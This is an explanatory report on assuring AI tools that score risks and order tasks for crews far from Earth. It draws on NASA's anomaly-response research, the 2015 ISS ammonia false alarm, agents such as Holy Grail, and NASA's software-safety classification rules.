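# AI for risk evaluation and task prioritisation in crewed spaceflight: what assurance requires

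## Why distant crews may need help judging risk

Parts of a crewed spacecraft often malfunction, and somebody has to judge how dangerous each fault is and what the crew should do first. On NASA's missions, Mission Control in Houston has mostly done this. A crew on the way to Mars would be too far away to rely on Houston in the same way, so NASA is looking for artificial intelligence (AI) that could do part of the judging on board.

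An anomaly is any spacecraft behaviour that its operators did not expect. A risk score is a tool's estimate of how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, or both combined. A task order is the sequence in which the tool recommends that the crew do its tasks. Time to effect is the time left before a fault causes harm if nobody acts.

### How Mission Control judges risk today

*The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2024) describes a Mission Control network of more than 80 people during the day. Between 15 and 20 specialists in the front room watch data and send commands to the vehicle. Others work in support rooms and in the Mission Evaluation Room, where engineers investigate faults. The front room is staffed around the clock, with slightly fewer people overnight. Astronauts on the International Space Station (ISS) typically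 cannot see the telemetry, the measurements the vehicle sends down, because they are not expected to monitor it.

Controllers work from flight rules, which are decisions agreed before the mission about what to do in a given situation. When a fault matches a rule, its danger has already been assessed. Controllers also plan the crew's day, so they manage the schedule when an urgent repair displaces other work.

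Flight rules do not cover every failure, however. In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule was approaching the ISS on its first crewed flight when five thrusters failed. After the third failure the crew could no longer abort the docking, and after the fourth the astronaut Butch Wilmore could not fully control the vehicle. Mission teams recovered four of the thrusters through test firings, and the capsule docked. In *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot*, a 2025 talk on operations far from Earth, Wu said the ground team was analysing failures in real time, "close to or outside of flight rules".

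### The four steps of anomaly response

In *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*, Buckland, Parisi and colleagues divide the response to an anomaly into four steps: detecting the event, diagnosing it, deciding on an intervention, and carrying it out. On the ISS, ground teams lead all four.

Detection means recognising that something has departed from the expected, but it also requires sorting signals by how much attention they need. Wu counts 660 "Class 2" alarms over the life of the ISS, about 29 a year. Each signals that crew or ground must act at once to prevent injury, death or damage. Far fewer events turn out to need urgent diagnosis by experts. A risk score could give a first estimate of which signal deserves attention.

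Engineers diagnose a problem by proposing causes and testing them, in repeated rounds. The crew carries out some tests at the ground's direction, and controllers run others remotely, sometimes without the crew's knowledge. A diagnosis changes the risk score, since the same drop in pressure might come from a faulty sensor or a hole. It also lets engineers estimate the time to effect, because different causes do damage at different speeds.

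To choose an intervention, a large team on the ground lists the options and compares them by risk, benefit, cost and crew time. Each option, including doing nothing, needs its own risk score. The crew then carries out the work while ground staff follow the procedure live, often reading the steps aloud. The crew commonly pauses for an answer from the ground before continuing.

A task order draws on the whole sequence, and it matters most when two problems need the same few crew members. The crew cannot set the order by severity alone. For example, one fault could kill the crew but leave three days to fix it, while a less serious one will ruin a carbon dioxide scrubber in an hour. A crew that fixes the more serious fault first may lose the scrubber unnecessarily.

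### What distance takes away

A radio signal from Mars can take about 20 minutes to reach Earth. Parisi and colleagues put the maximum at 22 minutes each way, and add that the Sun blocks all contact for nearly two weeks when it comes between the planets. In the slides that accompanied their paper, Buckland, Parisi and colleagues (2022) show how this delays advice. The telemetry takes 20 minutes to arrive, the experts need perhaps 15 minutes to work on the problem, and the answer takes another 20 minutes to return. The crew then receives advice based on the vehicle's state 55 minutes earlier. If a fault would take effect sooner than that, the crew has to deal with it alone.

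Communication delays start to affect crews well short of Mars. On Wu's notional scale of round-trip delays, the crew has to pilot the vehicle at about 3 seconds, as the Apollo 11 astronauts did when they landed. At 5 to 10 seconds it has to carry out complex tasks without live support, at 1 to 5 minutes to make urgent decisions alone, and at around 10 minutes to manage the vehicle's state by itself. Parisi and colleagues expect delays of 4 to 14 seconds on the Artemis missions to the Moon, which would already reduce controllers' ability to catch a crew member's mistake in time.

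Experiments support only part of this scale. Parisi and colleagues searched two decades of research and found 22 eligible papers. Four tested problem-solving under a Mars-like delay, but all four used five minutes each way, not the maximum. In one of these experiments, by Fischer and Mosier in 2014, teams took significantly longer to repair system failures with a delay, mostly when they communicated by voice. But Karasinski (2025), summarising the results, also notes a sign that teams without a delay were more prone to incorrect repairs. Delay clearly slows joint work, but the claim that it makes the work worse at Mars distances rests largely on reconstructed timelines of past ISS anomalies, which NASA's analysts extended to fit a voyage to Mars.

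Distance also reduces a crew's options. An ISS crew can use up a spare part and wait for a supply ship to bring another. If oxygen is leaking, a delivery of oxygen gives engineers more time to work out what to do. A Mars crew has only what it launched with, and would often have to repair a component where an ISS crew would replace the whole unit.

A crew on the ISS can return to Earth early if something goes wrong, but a crew bound for Mars would soon lose that option. Crew-11, made up of three astronauts and one cosmonaut, launched to the ISS on 1 August 2025. On 9 January 2026, Spaceflight Now's *Crew-11* coverage reported that they would come home early because of a medical issue, which NASA did not disclose. The plan for what the outlet called a "medical evacuation" had them undock at 5:05 p.m. Eastern time on 14 January and splash down off California at 3:41 the next morning, less than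 eleven hours later. A crew could leave the same way if the station were failing. Valinia, Folta and colleagues (2023), in *Risk trade-space analysis for safe human expeditions to Mars*, note that on a Mars mission the options for abort or evacuation shrink dramatically soon after departure. A risk score built on ISS experience would therefore implicitly assume that the crew can leave.

### How often urgent anomalies occur

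Valinia and colleagues report 67 high-priority anomalies on the ISS from 2001 to 2019, of which 33 were incidents in the vehicle's systems that required urgent diagnosis. Those 33 incidents over 19 years give the figure NASA usually quotes, 1.7 a year. For Apollo, the analysts found 362 anomalies in the mission reports for the 11 crewed flights. They classed 35 as urgent, about three per mission, based partly on expert judgement and partly on a list of significant incidents that NASA's safety office keeps. On 10 of the 11 missions, the crew relied heavily on Mission Control's real-time expertise to handle a significant anomaly.

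If urgent anomalies occur independently at a constant rate of 1.7 a year, as on the ISS, the probability of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−1.7*t*). That is 13 per cent for a 30-day mission, 57 per cent for a six-month mission and 97 per cent for a two-year mission, on which a crew should expect three or four. NASA's own statements are consistent with these numbers. Buckland and colleagues put the rate of malfunctions and errors above 10 per cent even on missions shorter than 30 days. NASA's 2022 report *Safe Human Expeditions Beyond Low Earth Orbit* puts the chance of a high-consequence problem of uncertain origin during the transit to Mars above 50 per cent, an estimate it calls conservative.

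The rate has not been constant, though. In the first six years of the ISS, urgent anomalies occurred three or four times a year. That accounts for 18 to 24 of the 33 and leaves roughly one a year for the later period. A Mars ship on its first long voyage would probably resemble the new station more than the older one. At 3.5 urgent anomalies a year, the chance of at least one in six months rises to 83 per cent.

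Apollo's record suggests an even higher rate of urgent anomalies. The analysts' average of about three anomalies per mission day implies about 120 days of flight in total, and so an urgent anomaly every three or four days, compared with one every seven months on the ISS. The comparison is rough because Apollo spacecraft were early designs, they spent much of their time in demanding manoeuvres, and the two counts use different criteria. Nobody knows where a Mars vehicle would fall between them, and it may also be simpler than the ISS, with fewer parts to fail. The figure of 1.7 suggests that urgent anomalies are normal, but it is a weak forecast for a vehicle that does not yet exist.

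### Why NASA rates the risk high

NASA places risks on a grid by scoring each one for likelihood and consequence, so a 5 × 2 is a very likely event with limited consequences. NASA's *Human System Risk Board* page explains that the board assigns these scores separately for each of eight reference missions, which differ in destination and duration, and revises them as evidence comes in. The space agencies use similar reasoning for faults in flight. Air has been leaking from the Russian Zvezda module of the ISS for years, and the rate rose from one pound a day in 2019 to a little over two pounds in February 2024. Later that year, an official report raised the leak to the highest risk level based on its likelihood and severity, according to Gizmodo's *The ISS Is in the Riskiest Period of Its Existence*.

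The board's entry for the problem of distant crews bore the name "risk of adverse outcomes due to inadequate human-systems integration architecture". The architecture in question is the whole arrangement of crew, vehicle, ground experts, data and displays that keeps a mission going. NASA has since renamed the entry the Earth Independent Human-Systems Operations risk. The current statement, in NASA's *Risk of Adverse Mission Outcomes Due to Earth Independent Human-Systems Operations*, still concerns a crew unable to respond adequately to unanticipated critical malfunctions or to perform safety-critical procedures. Buckland and colleagues gave these scores for it in 2022:

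| Mission | Likelihood × consequence | NASA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit, up to 1 year | 5 × 2 | Accepted |
| Lunar orbit, up to 1 year | 5 × 2 | Requires mitigation or a refined standard |
| Lunar orbit and surface, up to 1 year | 5 × 3 | Requires mitigation |
| Mars, preparatory, under 1 year | 5 × 4 | Requires mitigation |
| Mars, planetary, 730 to 1,224 days | 5 × 5 | Requires mitigation |

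Likelihood is 5 in every row, but the consequence changes. A malfunction that prevents an ISS crew from meeting some of its objectives could cause a Mars crew to lose the mission or their lives, because there is less help, fewer spares and no quick way home. NASA colours the risk red, meaning high, for the lunar surface and Mars. A risk-scoring tool should therefore take account of both the fault and the situation, since the same failed pump can pose a different risk on different days of the voyage.

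Better engineering and training would not remove a distant crew's need for help. Valinia and colleagues accept that testing and more robust design would reduce the number of anomalies, but only for failure modes that somebody has thought of. Training is limited by how much a small crew can learn. Buckland and colleagues' slides compare about 660 years of combined console experience on the ground with some 91 years of relevant work experience in a crew of four, who must also learn every system while each controller specialises in one. The slides list "Artificial Intelligence will address anomalies" among the erroneous assumptions that come from looking at one remedy alone. NASA's analysts want progress on reliability, AI, ground support and training together.

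### What NASA has asked industry for

In January 2026 NASA published a request for information on AI for anomaly response. The request does not commit the agency to buying anything. NASA (2026) wants a crew to be able to work without ground support for limited periods, during faults that designers did not fully predict and that would take effect in the short or medium term. It has divided the work into five projects: diagnosing known faults, generating hypotheses about unknown ones, composing new procedures, checking those procedures, and supporting the crew's decisions.

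Several of the eight main objectives effectively describe a risk score. The software should rank possible diagnoses at whatever level of detail the evidence allows, even if that is only "unknown electrical fault in subsystem C". It should predict a fault's further effects, including hazard to the crew and damage to the mission, and give a likelihood for each. It should also estimate the time to each effect and state how uncertain the estimate is. NASA also wants the software to use what the crew notices, down to a remark such as "I smell smoke". None of the objectives includes ranking all the tasks that compete for the crew's time, although such a ranking would need these likelihoods and times.

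The most ambitious objective is for software to write a procedure, with the crew's input, when no approved one exists. A separate check should establish that the procedure is safe and effective before anyone carries it out. This goes beyond the role Buckland and colleagues described in 2022, when they expected AI to help a small crew monitor data but not to replace human creativity and problem-solving. NASA is testing candidate software on power distribution systems, a urine processor and a carbon dioxide scrubber, using simulated, laboratory and ISS data.

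### Advice, action and the burden of proof

Spacecraft already carry automation that can control them. Starliner, for example, docked itself once most of its thrusters were working again. An advisory tool makes recommendations but cannot command the spacecraft. NASA's request is closer to an advisory tool, since the crew leads the diagnosis and executes the procedures. But NASA also asks for integration with flight software and fault management, so a builder has to decide early which commands, if any, the tool can send.

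Any such tool would fly on a vehicle that needs human rating, NASA's process for certifying that a space system is fit to carry people. NASA's *HSI Handbook* (2021) describes a human-rated system as one that accommodates human needs, uses human capabilities effectively, controls hazards with enough certainty for human operations and, as far as practical, can bring the crew back safely from a hazardous situation. *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024) sets out the detailed requirements for missions beyond Earth orbit.

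One way to present the evidence is an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The provider has to make that argument convincing to the buyer. NASA's request lists assurance cases for machine learning among the methods of interest. The stated use matters because evidence that a tool ranks pump faults well for controllers in Houston does not show that a tired crew of four can rely on it with no one to ask.

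A person between the software and the controls has a chance to catch an error, but the error can still do harm. A system is safety-critical if it can contribute to death, injury or loss of the vehicle by failing or by giving wrong information, so an advisory tool can be safety-critical even if it never sends a command. If it reports that a scrubber fault will do harm in six hours when it will do so in one, the crew may finish another job first and lose the scrubber. Automation can also increase people's workload. Wu cites earlier research in which this happened, especially in abnormal situations, when the designers had not considered how people and system would work together.

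## Defining the tool's job and how it could fail

A builder has to decide what a tool is for before collecting evidence that it works. A statement of use is a short written record of that decision.

### The statement of use

The statement should answer five questions: which decision the tool feeds, who reads its output, how fast that person must act, what the tool may never do, and what the crew does without it. "Helps the crew manage risk" answers none of them. For a tool that watches the carbon dioxide scrubbers, a usable statement might be:

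> When a scrubber fault triggers an alarm, the tool estimates the time to effect and gives a range. The astronaut on watch uses the estimate to decide, within ten minutes of the alarm, whether to interrupt the current task. The tool may never command the scrubber, silence an alarm or remove a task from the schedule. If the tool has given no estimate after five minutes, the crew assumes one hour to effect and starts the repair.

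Each part of this statement affects what the testers must measure. Because it names a decision, they can count wrong decisions and ignore errors that don't change the decision, such as an estimate of five hours when the truth is six. A correct answer in the twelfth minute is too late and counts as a failure. Test participants should resemble an astronaut on watch, who may be tired and is probably not a scrubber specialist. Engineers can block the forbidden actions in the software, so safety does not depend on the crew remembering them.

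The last sentence of the statement gives a baseline. Suppose 20 scrubber faults occur on a voyage and two of them need repair within the hour. A crew without the tool stops work 20 times, 18 of them needlessly, and loses no scrubber. Now suppose the tool judges all 18 slow faults correctly but misjudges one of the fast ones. It is right 19 times out of 20 and spares the crew 18 interruptions, but the crew loses a scrubber. On a ship that cannot get a replacement, losing the scrubber is probably worse than 18 needless interruptions.

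### How much of the judging to delegate

In its most limited role, a tool gathers evidence and leaves the conclusion to the crew. It might fetch the last day's pressure readings, the relevant flight rule and the record of a similar fault. The crew can check each item, which makes mistakes easier to catch, but they still have to interpret the evidence without a specialist's help.

A risk score adds a conclusion that testers can check against what happened over many cases and that the crew can use to compare faults. But a single number loses information. A 1 per cent chance of killing four people and a 4 per cent chance of killing one both come to 0.04 expected deaths, yet a commander might treat them very differently. A single score also leaves out the time to effect, which the tool would have to report separately.

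When two repairs need the same people, a task order is closer to what the crew needs than a set of risk scores. To produce one, the tool needs data on who is free, who has trained for the repair and which job needs equipment that is in use on another. The order can still be wrong even if every risk score is right. A list that gives only the order also doesn't show whether the first two tasks are nearly tied or far apart in priority.

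A crew with two minutes to decide may want a single recommended action, because it is the quickest to read. But it leaves out the alternatives, so an astronaut who doubts the advice has to work out another option from scratch. That seems likely to encourage commission errors, in which people follow a tool's advice even though it is wrong.

For faults that would do harm before anyone could respond, the tool can act unless a person vetoes the action, but the veto protects the crew only if someone has the time and information to use it. If the software waits 30 seconds and an astronaut needs two minutes to reach the display, the tool is in practice acting alone. Letting it do so can still be right if the crew can easily undo the action, engineers have approved it in advance, and a needless activation would do little harm.

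One tool can work at several of these levels, for instance by closing vents itself but only scoring the possible causes of the alarm. The statement of use should then give the level for each function. In a NASA (2026) podcast, Kevin Murphy, the agency's acting chief AI officer, said that AI was not making decisions for NASA at that time and must not override critical decision-making. He has also said, in TechTarget's *GenAI's role in a return trek to the moon and beyond*, that generative AI could in future adjust schedules as conditions change. A tool that changes an astronaut's schedule sets the order of tasks, and it is making a decision unless somebody must approve the change.

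### NASA's Holy Grail agent

NASA has already used AI to prepare for a decision about a crew's safety, although the work was done on the ground and over months. Before a crewed launch, the agency holds flight readiness reviews to decide whether the mission is "go" or "no-go". The evidence includes hazard reports, risk analyses, abort procedures and waivers. For Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, that evidence was spread across at least ten data domains, each with its own format and owners. Troy LeBlanc, chief information officer of NASA's Johnson Space Center, described the problem in a talk to the government-technology association ACT-IAC, published as *ICYMI ET&I Keynote Dr. Troy LeBlanc*.

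In November 2025 LeBlanc's team built an AI agent called Holy Grail for the office that oversees safety on NASA's Moon and Mars missions. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks. According to FedScoop's *From space photography to mission readiness, NASA turns to AI*, Holy Grail runs on Google's models. Safety engineers ask a question in plain language, and the agent searches all ten domains. It works out how the records relate to each other, which nobody had mapped in advance. It also reconciles figures that disagree, cites its sources and assembles a briefing package for the engineers to take to senior managers. LeBlanc said questions that used to take weeks now take minutes.

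In Chainguard's *Securing the next Moon Age*, a contractor describes what appears to be the same tool under another name. The developers first tried retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages related to a question and a language model answers from them. This broke up the large safety spreadsheets and lost the structure that gave the entries their meaning, so they connected the agent to structured tables instead. The contractor calls an answer that looks correct but has no traceable source "dangerous".

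Holy Grail's job is less clear than its design. LeBlanc said that it prepares a "risk-based recommendation" on whether it is safe to fly, but also that it does not answer the go or no-go question. Google Cloud went further and wrote that NASA used its agents to "power flight readiness and help ensure astronaut safety". These are different jobs and need different evidence. Testers could compare a recommendation with the judgement of an expert panel. To test a summary, they would mainly need to know what it leaves out.

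Even a summary with no recommendation shapes the decision, because managers can weigh only the hazards they are told about. In the best-known example from spaceflight, engineers and managers discussed before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, whether cold weather would affect the O-rings, the seals in the joints of the booster rockets. They had a chart of seal damage against temperature, but it showed only flights with damage. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident prints that chart alongside one of all the flights. *Case study*, a chapter of an online statistics text, explains that the engineers left out the undamaged flights because they thought these carried no information about temperature. Without those flights, the chart could mislead even if every point was accurate, and it supported the conclusion that the temperature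 data were inconclusive.

Holy Grail's agent decides which records belong together, which of two conflicting figures to keep, and what to put first. When two offices report different failure rates for the same valve, the disagreement may itself be the finding, and engineers lose that warning if the agent keeps one figure without flagging the conflict. Citations let an engineer check what is in the package but don't show what is missing.

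People also select what to include, as they did when they drew the Challenger chart. LeBlanc argues that the agent can find risk factors in tables and figures that a human reader might miss. This is plausible, and NASA could test it by planting known hazards in the ten domains and counting how many reach the briefing with and without the agent. No such evaluation appears to have been published. LeBlanc and the contractor describe speed and traceability but give no error rates, and FedScoop found no entry named Holy Grail in NASA's public inventory of AI uses.

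The safe return of Artemis II is weak evidence that the tool worked. If the package had omitted a hazard with a 1 in 100 chance of killing the crew, they would still have had a 99 in 100 chance of surviving it. Holy Grail was also only one input, since NASA credits its Ames Research Center with other software for flight readiness and risk assessment on the same mission.

### An AI agent in the flight controller's support team

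NASA and Microsoft are working on a tool that would operate during flight. In the prototype LeBlanc described, an AI agent serves as one of the back-room specialists who support a front-room controller, and the controller talks to it through the headset as they would to a colleague. For the first test, the agent might monitor the telemetry and announce, unprompted, that a temperature has passed a limit. NASA wants to know whether this helps controllers respond faster.

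Ordinary alarm software can already detect when a temperature passes a limit. In Axios' *AI could be the next space mission copilot* (2026), Microsoft's Heidi Connelly said an agent could autonomously do "telemetry triage". This is more ambitious because the agent would have to rank dangers, choosing which departures from normal deserve attention first. Testing how promptly it reports exceeded limits would provide little evidence of how well it ranks dangers.

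The statement of use for such an agent must also define what it means when the agent doesn't report a reading. If ten readings drift and the agent reports two, the controller may assume that the other eight are harmless. The agent may have classified them as harmless, but it may also have lost the data or not have been assigned to monitor them. A human specialist would normally tell the controller which of these had happened.

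Another NASA assistant, MERAIDA, serves the engineers who support the flight software of Orion, the capsule that carried the Artemis II crew. In their slides, *The Role of AI in JSC Engineering*, Wang and Delgado explain that it searches flight rules and fault records, shows where its information came from and runs on local computers. They list its purposes as fault diagnosis, troubleshooting and decision support, which could cover anything from finding a document to recommending a repair. They report no test results. NASA is working on using it in the control centre.

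### The ammonia false alarm of January 2015

A builder can work out what a statement of use must cover by taking a real event and asking where a tool could have made it worse. One well-documented event happened on the ISS. Water loops inside the station collect heat from the equipment and pass it through heat exchangers to ammonia loops outside. The two fluids stay apart unless an exchanger breaks. Ammonia of this purity can kill even in small quantities, so controllers watch the accumulator, a tank in the water loop. NASA's *Day in the Life* (2018), a chapter from a book by the station's flight directors, explains that a sudden rise in the tank's level means another fluid is entering the loop, and the only other fluid that can reach it is ammonia.

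On 14 January 2015 the accumulator reading for a loop in the Node 2 module jumped by 15 per cent, to 55 per cent, and the loop pressure rose by about 5 kilopascals. *ISS returning to normal following false ammonia leak alert* (Harding, 2015) takes these figures from the investigating engineers' notes. The jump set off a toxic-atmosphere alarm, and the station's software immediately stopped the fans and closed the vents between modules. Two seconds after the alarm, three cards in the computer that relayed the data failed their self-tests, and the controllers could no longer see the accumulator level.

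The six crew members put on masks, moved to the Russian segment, which has no ammonia systems, and closed the hatch. They measured the air there and found no ammonia. Meanwhile, ground controllers shut down the water loop, bypassed the suspect exchanger and stopped the pump of the ammonia loop connected to it. They then had to switch off equipment they could no longer cool.

When the cabin pressure had not risen after a short time, ground teams let the crew back in. The pressure rose soon afterwards, and the crew had to isolate itself again. Ground teams first took the rise as confirmation of a leak, but later attributed it to the response, mainly the stopped ventilation, with the equipment shutdowns and the crew's breathing apparatus as possible contributors. A monitor in the Japanese module could have measured ammonia in the evacuated part of the station, but nobody had plugged it in, and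 the crew could no longer reach it.

Controllers worked out what had happened by comparing the data with what a leak should look like. A fast leak would have filled the accumulator, burst the loop and sent a mixture of water and ammonia into the cabin. A slow leak would have raised the accumulator level gradually, and ammonia might not have been measurable in the air for up to a day. The data did not fit a fast leak. Controllers restarted the water loop to check its pressures, then switched the data computer off and on again. This restored the accumulator reading, which was normal.

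Terry Virts and Samantha Cristoforetti went back in wearing masks at 2:05 p.m. Houston time and found no ammonia (collectSPACE, 2015). The crew had lost the day's planned work. NASA's *New Book Offers Inside Look at Station Flight Controllers* gives the time of the alarm as 2:49 a.m., but NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015) gives it as 3:58. Anyone who replays the event as a test should first settle the times from the telemetry, because testers cannot judge an estimate of time to effect when the recorded start may be wrong by about an hour.

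The first response required no AI. The software followed a fixed rule, the crew followed a memorised procedure, and treating the alarm as real was right. Deciding when to go back was harder. If a tool had wrongly classified the module as safe, the crew could have died. Wrongly keeping them out would have meant more hours of lost work and cooling, which the ISS could withstand but a ship on the way to Mars might not. The statement of use for this event should therefore identify re-entry as the decision the tool supports.

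A tool could easily have repeated the ground's mistake about cabin pressure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it put the probability of a leak at 20 per cent before the pressure rose, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that its model predicted a rise in 90 per cent of leaks and 5 per cent of false alarms. The rise would multiply the odds by 0.9/0.05 = 18, giving 4.5 to 1, or 82 per cent. But with the ventilation off, the pressure might rise in 80 per cent of false alarms as well. The multiplier would then be 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, raising the probability from 20 per cent to only 22. The tool therefore needs data on what the crew and the automatic systems have already done, or it will treat the effects of the response as evidence of the danger.

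The tool would also need to allow for causes that nobody had listed. The flight directors' book says that experts had considered the failure behind this alarm not credible. A tool that could only rank causes from a fixed list might have put the leak first because the actual cause was not on the list.

### Six failures to look for

The ammonia alarm and the scrubber example suggest six failures that a builder should plan for:

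| Failure | Example | Effect | How it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed danger | The tool rates a slow ammonia leak as a sensor fault | The crew returns to contaminated air | A separate gas measurement, or harm to the crew; in tests, faults that the testers plant |
| False alarm | The tool reports a leak when a data computer has failed | The crew loses work and cooling, and may take the next alarm less seriously | An independent measurement finds no ammonia |
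| Wrong order | A severe fault with three days to spare comes before a scrubber with one hour | The crew loses the scrubber | A task runs out of time while the crew works on one that could have waited |
| Outdated order | The scrubber starts to fail faster, but the list does not change | The crew follows advice that was right this morning | The list is older than the latest change in the vehicle |
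| False certainty | The tool gives a cause 99 per cent when the evidence supports 60 | The crew stops looking for other causes | Over many cases, causes rated at 99 per cent prove right much less often |
| Shared bad sensor | Two readings agree because both pass through the same broken computer | The crew counts one error as two confirmations | The agreement ends when the crew restarts the computer or uses another instrument |

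Some of these failures are much easier to notice than others. The crew will usually discover a false alarm within hours. They can see at once that a task order is outdated if the display shows when the tool last updated it and what has changed since. One wrong answer doesn't establish false certainty, because a cause rated at 99 per cent should occasionally prove wrong. Detecting false certainty takes a long record of cases, and urgent anomalies are too rare in flight to provide one.

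The failures also combine. In January 2015 a faulty data computer caused a false alarm. If both the level and the pressure readings passed through that computer, as seems likely, their agreement was weak evidence of a real danger, and a tool that treated them as independent would have overestimated the probability of one. Making the tool more cautious cannot remove every failure, because a lower threshold for warnings reduces missed dangers but adds false alarms, at a rate that depends on how rare real dangers are.

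### A triage design for the same alarm

*Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) presents a design for handling such an event without help from Houston. Two of the three researchers are at NASA's Ames Research Center. They limit the tool to the period after an alarm, when the cause is still uncertain. It does not detect anomalies or manage emergencies.

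In this design, an AI agent talks with the crew and may propose actions that gather information, chosen from a fixed catalogue. Actions that change the vehicle or commit the crew to something need the crew's authorisation, except for protective steps that engineers have approved in advance, such as closing vents. The agent cannot set the probability of a cause or approve its own requests. Separate programs with fixed rules rank the causes, check permissions and keep the official record. A reading that the agent's language model invents in conversation does not automatically enter the record.

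Lopez-Francos and colleagues work through the ammonia alarm as if it happened on the way to Mars. The vents close automatically and the crew moves to a safe area. The agent asks whether anyone noticed irritation, haze, droplets or unusual noise before leaving. Nobody did, which makes a leak less likely, but the crew stays isolated because a leak would be so dangerous. A free-flying robot already inside the closed module then takes pictures and measures temperature and ammonia near the heat exchanger. It finds nothing unusual, and diagnostics show a fault in the data computer, so the tool moves "instrument error" to the top of its list. With the crew's permission, a fixed program restarts the computer and the alarm clears. The tool still does not declare the module safe. The crew has to measure the cabin air independently and confirm the result.

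The design includes specific defences against several of the six failures. Its record distinguishes a measurement that found no ammonia from one that failed or that nobody made, which would have mattered with the unplugged monitor. The record also stores the source of each reading, so a diagnostic program could detect that two readings came through the same computer. The software checks the age of each item of evidence before accepting it. The design does not address wrong order, because it ranks causes rather than the tasks competing for the crew's time.

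Parts of the scenario are easier than the real event. The absence of irritation or haze is weak evidence against a slow leak, since ammonia might take a day to reach measurable levels. On the ISS, the exchangers sit outside the pressure hull, where a robot in the cabin could not inspect them. The scenario also omits the rise in cabin pressure that misled ground controllers in 2015.

Lopez-Francos and colleagues built a prototype and report one complete run. The telemetry was synthetic, the equipment rack was a mock-up, the ammonia reading was simulated, and a mobile robot on the ground stood in for the free-flying one. The AI models ran locally, as a Mars crew would need them to, and the parts worked together from the alarm to the crew's approval. The researchers write that this demonstrates integration but does not show that diagnoses or crew decisions improve. Nobody has yet tested the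 design's accuracy. The researchers leave trials with missing, delayed and conflicting evidence to future work, although the ISS controllers had to cope with both a missing ammonia reading and a misleading rise in pressure.

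## Finding the rules the tool must meet

A prototype like the ammonia triage tool can run in a laboratory under few rules. Before such a tool can fly, NASA has to give the software a class from A to F according to its role and decide separately whether it is safety-critical. These decisions largely determine how the builder has to write the code, how much testing it needs and who has to approve exceptions.

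### When advice becomes safety-critical

The project manager and NASA's safety organisation decide together whether a piece of software is safety-critical. They apply criteria from NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety* (2022), the standard numbered NASA-STD-8739.8. According to NASA's *Determination of Safety-Critical Software*, a page in the agency's software handbook, meeting any one of five criteria is enough:

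- The software causes or contributes to a hazardous condition or event.
- It controls or mitigates such a condition.
- It controls safety-critical functions.
- It limits the damage if a hazardous event occurs.
- It detects a potentially hazardous state, reports it and takes corrective action.

The first criterion is broad enough to cover wrong advice from a tool that controls nothing. NASA also lists questions to help engineers find software causes of hazards, and two of them apply closely to a risk-scoring tool. One is whether the software processes or displays data that people use for safety-critical decisions. The other is whether its analysis affects hazardous operations, including manual ones.

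The decision has to follow from a hazard analysis, in which engineers trace how a failure could lead to harm. They also consider independent protection, such as a separate alarm with a fixed limit that might warn the crew about carbon dioxide even if the tool has rated the scrubber healthy. The alarm lowers the risk but doesn't necessarily change the classification, because the tool's output could still lead the crew to believe the alarm can wait.

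### Two versions of one tool

Suppose a company sells two versions of a program that ranks tasks. Both use the same method, but one ranks the crew's experiments and the other ranks repairs to life support.

NASA's software engineering directive, NPR 7150.2D (2022), reserves class A for software needed to operate a crewed vehicle, keep its cabin habitable or achieve the mission's primary objectives. Class C includes software whose defects could harm secondary objectives or cause operational problems. Class E is for prototypes that nobody uses for operational decisions, and it cannot include safety-critical software.

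The experiment version probably belongs in class C if the experiments are a secondary objective. It isn't safety-critical if the hazard analysis finds no way for a bad ranking to hurt anyone, but engineers could easily overlook one. For example, the tool might schedule a furnace experiment while the ship is short of power, or give an experiment the hour in which an astronaut was due to change an air filter. The builder can prevent both by letting the tool rank only experiments that someone has already approved for that day, within crew time set aside for science.

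The repair version is harder to keep out of class A, since NASA names life support and failure detection among the examples of that class. The company could argue that the tool isn't needed to keep the cabin habitable, because the crew could rank the repairs themselves. That argument is reasonable on the ISS, where controllers already rank repairs, but much weaker on a Mars ship whose designers are relying on the tool. Where two classes seem to apply, NASA uses the higher one. The repair version would be safety-critical whichever class it received, because wrongly ranking a scrubber last could let carbon dioxide build up.

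Combining both versions in one product could be expensive. Under NASA-STD-8739.8, NASA's reviewers check that the design isolates safety-critical code and data from everything else. If a single model ranked both experiments and repairs, its safety-critical part could not be isolated, so the whole model would have to meet the stricter rules.

### What the classification demands of the code

A company that supplies class A software needs a rating of at least level 3 on CMMI, an industry scale for how well an organisation manages its development work. NASA wants an off-the-shelf component verified to the same level as one developed for the job, so buying a commercial AI model does not remove the need for testing.

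NPR 7150.2D adds twelve protections for safety-critical software. Several cover commands. For example, the software must reject a command that arrives out of sequence and could cause a hazard. Others matter even for a tool that only advises. The software must check the integrity of its inputs and outputs, which could catch a frozen sensor reading. It must also respond to an abnormal condition soon enough to prevent harm, so an estimate that takes longer than the time to effect fails this requirement.

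Safety-critical software must also start and restart in a known safe state, and the builder has to decide which state is safe for a tool that ranks tasks. Showing "no ranking available" is probably safer than showing yesterday's list, which the crew might mistake for today's.

NASA then sets two limits that testers can measure. One is on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code, which must be 15 or lower. The other is a form of test coverage called modified condition/decision coverage. Testers have to show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For instance, a conventional program might tell the crew to interrupt their work if carbon dioxide is high and either the scrubber or the fan has failed. Four tests are enough:

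| Carbon dioxide high | Scrubber failed | Fan failed | Interrupt work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The top two rows differ only in carbon dioxide, so they show that carbon dioxide affects the result. Comparing the first and third rows shows the same for the scrubber, and comparing the last two shows it for the fan. If a programmer had left out the fan, the last test would fail.

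A neural network could pass both checks even if its rankings were useless. Its behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers set during training. The code around them mostly multiplies and adds, with few decisions, so every input runs through much the same lines. A few inputs might therefore achieve full coverage even if the network ranks every scrubber fault last.

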